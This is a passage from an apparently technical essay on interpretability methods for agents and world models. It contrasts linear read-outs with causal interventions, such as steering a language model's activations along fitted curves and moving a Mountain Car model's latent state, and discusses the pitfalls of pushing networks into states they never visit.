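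Suppose an agent's latent state has one coordinate for its position p and one for the corridor's brightness b, and its policy is a = −p/2. A linear read-out recovers the brightness perfectly, but changing b never changes the action. If the corridor gets steadily brighter from one end to the other, a read-out can recover the brightness from the position even when the network has no separate code for brightness.

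A similar problem affects claims about planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to find food and water in a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. The agents had no world model or training objective for planning, but a decoder could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state. Simmons-Edler et al. consider this a strong indicator of planning.

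However, agents that follow habitual routes are also predictable. After exploring, the agents mostly moved between food patches they had already found. Their internal state also contained their current position, because one training objective required them to track it. A decoder could therefore predict an agent's future position from its current position and usual routes, even if the agent had not chosen a destination in advance. A control could predict the future position from the current position, the heading and the patches visited so far. If this worked as well as decoding from the internal state, the internal state would add no evidence of a plan. If it worked less well, the next test would be to change the decoded destination inside the network and see whether the agent goes to the new one.

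*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the readable structure changed but the agent's success didn't. Its world model is a version of LeWM in which many latent coordinates are exactly zero, so we can see which coordinates form the active set at each moment. In a task where a gripper moves a cube, changes in the active set mainly followed the gripper's motion, with a correlation of 0.87. After an extra training term made the set change more smoothly over time, that correlation fell to 0.40, while the correlation with the cube's motion rose from 0.26 to 0.80 and the correlation with contact between gripper and cube rose from 0.05 to 0.61.

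The new active set is easier to interpret because it changes mostly when the gripper touches the cube, but planning success stayed the same. The planner compares whole latent vectors and has no separate step that checks which coordinates are active, so a more interpretable active set may not change how it ranks plans. The planner could still be using the active set, since two models can succeed equally often in different ways. Changing the active set within one trained model would test this more directly.

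### Moving activations along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in the language model whose internal and output curves matched closely. They replaced the internal state at layer 28 of 32 with a series of 50 points between the average states for two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday. One path between these averages followed the fitted curve, and the other was a straight line. They averaged the effect over 16 prompts.

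Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answer probabilities deviated from the output curve. They calculated the distance between two distributions p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) and accumulated it along the path.

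They also ran the test in reverse by searching for internal states that would make the answers follow the output curve. They then used R² to measure how closely the path through those states matched the internal curve, with the straight line as a baseline.

| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | R², path found from outputs | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
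| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The replacement changed only the internal state, so the position of that state affects the answer. This is better evidence of use than any read-out, but layer 28 is close to the output, so some effect was to be expected. The curve was also built to pass through the average states for the intermediate answers, so a path along it from Tuesday to Friday has to pass through a typical Wednesday state. A path made of straight segments between the same averages would test whether the curve itself matters or only the average states on it. The reverse search is stronger in this respect because it targeted the right outputs rather than the internal curve, although the match for ages was modest.

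The same method worked in two dimensions. The model read random walks over a 5 by 5 grid whose cells were labelled with arbitrary words, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to its internal states. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, while moving along the other did the opposite. The words were not arranged this way in the training data, so the model must have built the layout while reading the prompt.

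### The mountain-car example

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small world model of Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The model's encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, a recurrent network combines them with the action, and a decoder predicts the next image. The model learned from random actions and had no goal or policy. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the same example.

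The encoded images formed a curved string ordered by the car's position. The string almost closes into a loop because the model places images of the left wall next to images of the goal, although the two aren't close on the track. Straight-line distance between latent states correlated at only 0.06 with distance along the output curve, while distance along the string correlated at 0.99.

The researchers then moved the encoded state through 20 points between positions −0.4 and 0.4. The decoded car moved smoothly up the hill when the state followed the string, but when the state followed the straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to the end. In Goodfire's version, some straight paths also passed close to the code for an unrelated position, and the car appeared at that position.

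The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems. In the language model, the output curve came from the model's answers. Here, Wurgaft and colleagues computed the probability of each position from the distance between the encoded state and the average encoding for that position:

p(b) ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖/0.5)

where v is the encoded state and μ_b is the average for position b. Both curves therefore come from the same encodings, and some agreement between them is built in.

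The images are more independent evidence only if the network's decoder produced them, and the paper describes them as decoded frames. In the interactive demo, however, each frame is a blend of the 20 nearest recorded images, according to Goodfire's caption. A point far from the string would look blurred there even if the decoder gave a sharp picture, so the demo shows how far a path is from real states but not how the model responds.

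Even with decoded images, the experiment shows only that the model's predictions depend on where the state lies along the string. There was no agent, so it can't show that an agent's actions depend on this too. One could test this by adding a planner, moving the encoded car from the bottom of the valley to partway up the left slope, and checking whether the planner switches to the action that suits the new position.

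### States the network never visits

Interventions face a general objection. If we push a network into a state that it never reaches on its own, its response may reveal nothing about how it normally works. Suppose the policy is

a = −p/2 + max(0, b − 2)

and the brightness b is always between 0 and 1. In normal operation, brightness has no effect. Setting b to 5 changes the action by 3, and we might conclude that the agent uses brightness. The opposite mistake is also possible. A large push can make the output incoherent, so that we miss information that the agent does use. Ren and Liu saw this kind of breakdown when they pushed their Sudoku solver in arbitrary directions, and Francisco and colleagues deliberately tested states outside the training data.

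One reply is to use only states that the network has produced itself, by recording the whole latent state in one situation and inserting it in another. In an agent with memory, even this can create an unnatural combination, because at the next step the agent may receive an image from the right room while holding a memory from the left room. Replacing only a few coordinates can create an unnatural combination within a single state.

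Another reply is to keep the intervention small. In the example, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the action unchanged, which correctly describes normal operation. A pullback metric based on the action probabilities does the same with infinitely small steps. But the effect of a small push may be hard to distinguish from noise, and if the state lies near an attractor, the network's dynamics may cancel the push before it affects an action. Researchers can instead increase the push gradually and report, at each size, both the effect and the distance to the nearest recorded state. If the effect appears only once that distance exceeds the usual distance between recorded neighbours, the unfamiliar state probably caused it. Researchers can also compare the effect with that of random pushes of the same size.

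Moving along a fitted curve allows larger changes while keeping the latent state close to those the agent normally produces, but it has drawbacks. Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order of the letters and ages and the known position of the car to fit their curves. For weekdays and months, they took the order from the angle of the average states around a loop, but they had to know which answer each state belonged to. For an unfamiliar agent, someone would first have to find out what the curve represents. Moving along a curve also changes everything that varies along it. If the corridor gets brighter towards one end, moving the latent state along the corridor changes position and brightness together, so the test can't show which of them the policy uses. Separating them requires a state with the brightness of one place and the position of another, which the agent may never have encountered.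 A better solution, where possible, is to train or test the agent in corridors with different lighting, so that such combinations occur naturally.

For agents that plan, we can avoid the objection entirely by changing how the planner measures distance. You et al. changed only this in LeWM's planner, using a graph cost, without changing any latent states, so the large gain in success must have come from the new distance measure. A policy network has no separate distance function to replace, so testing whether it uses the geometry still requires changing its latent states or retraining it.
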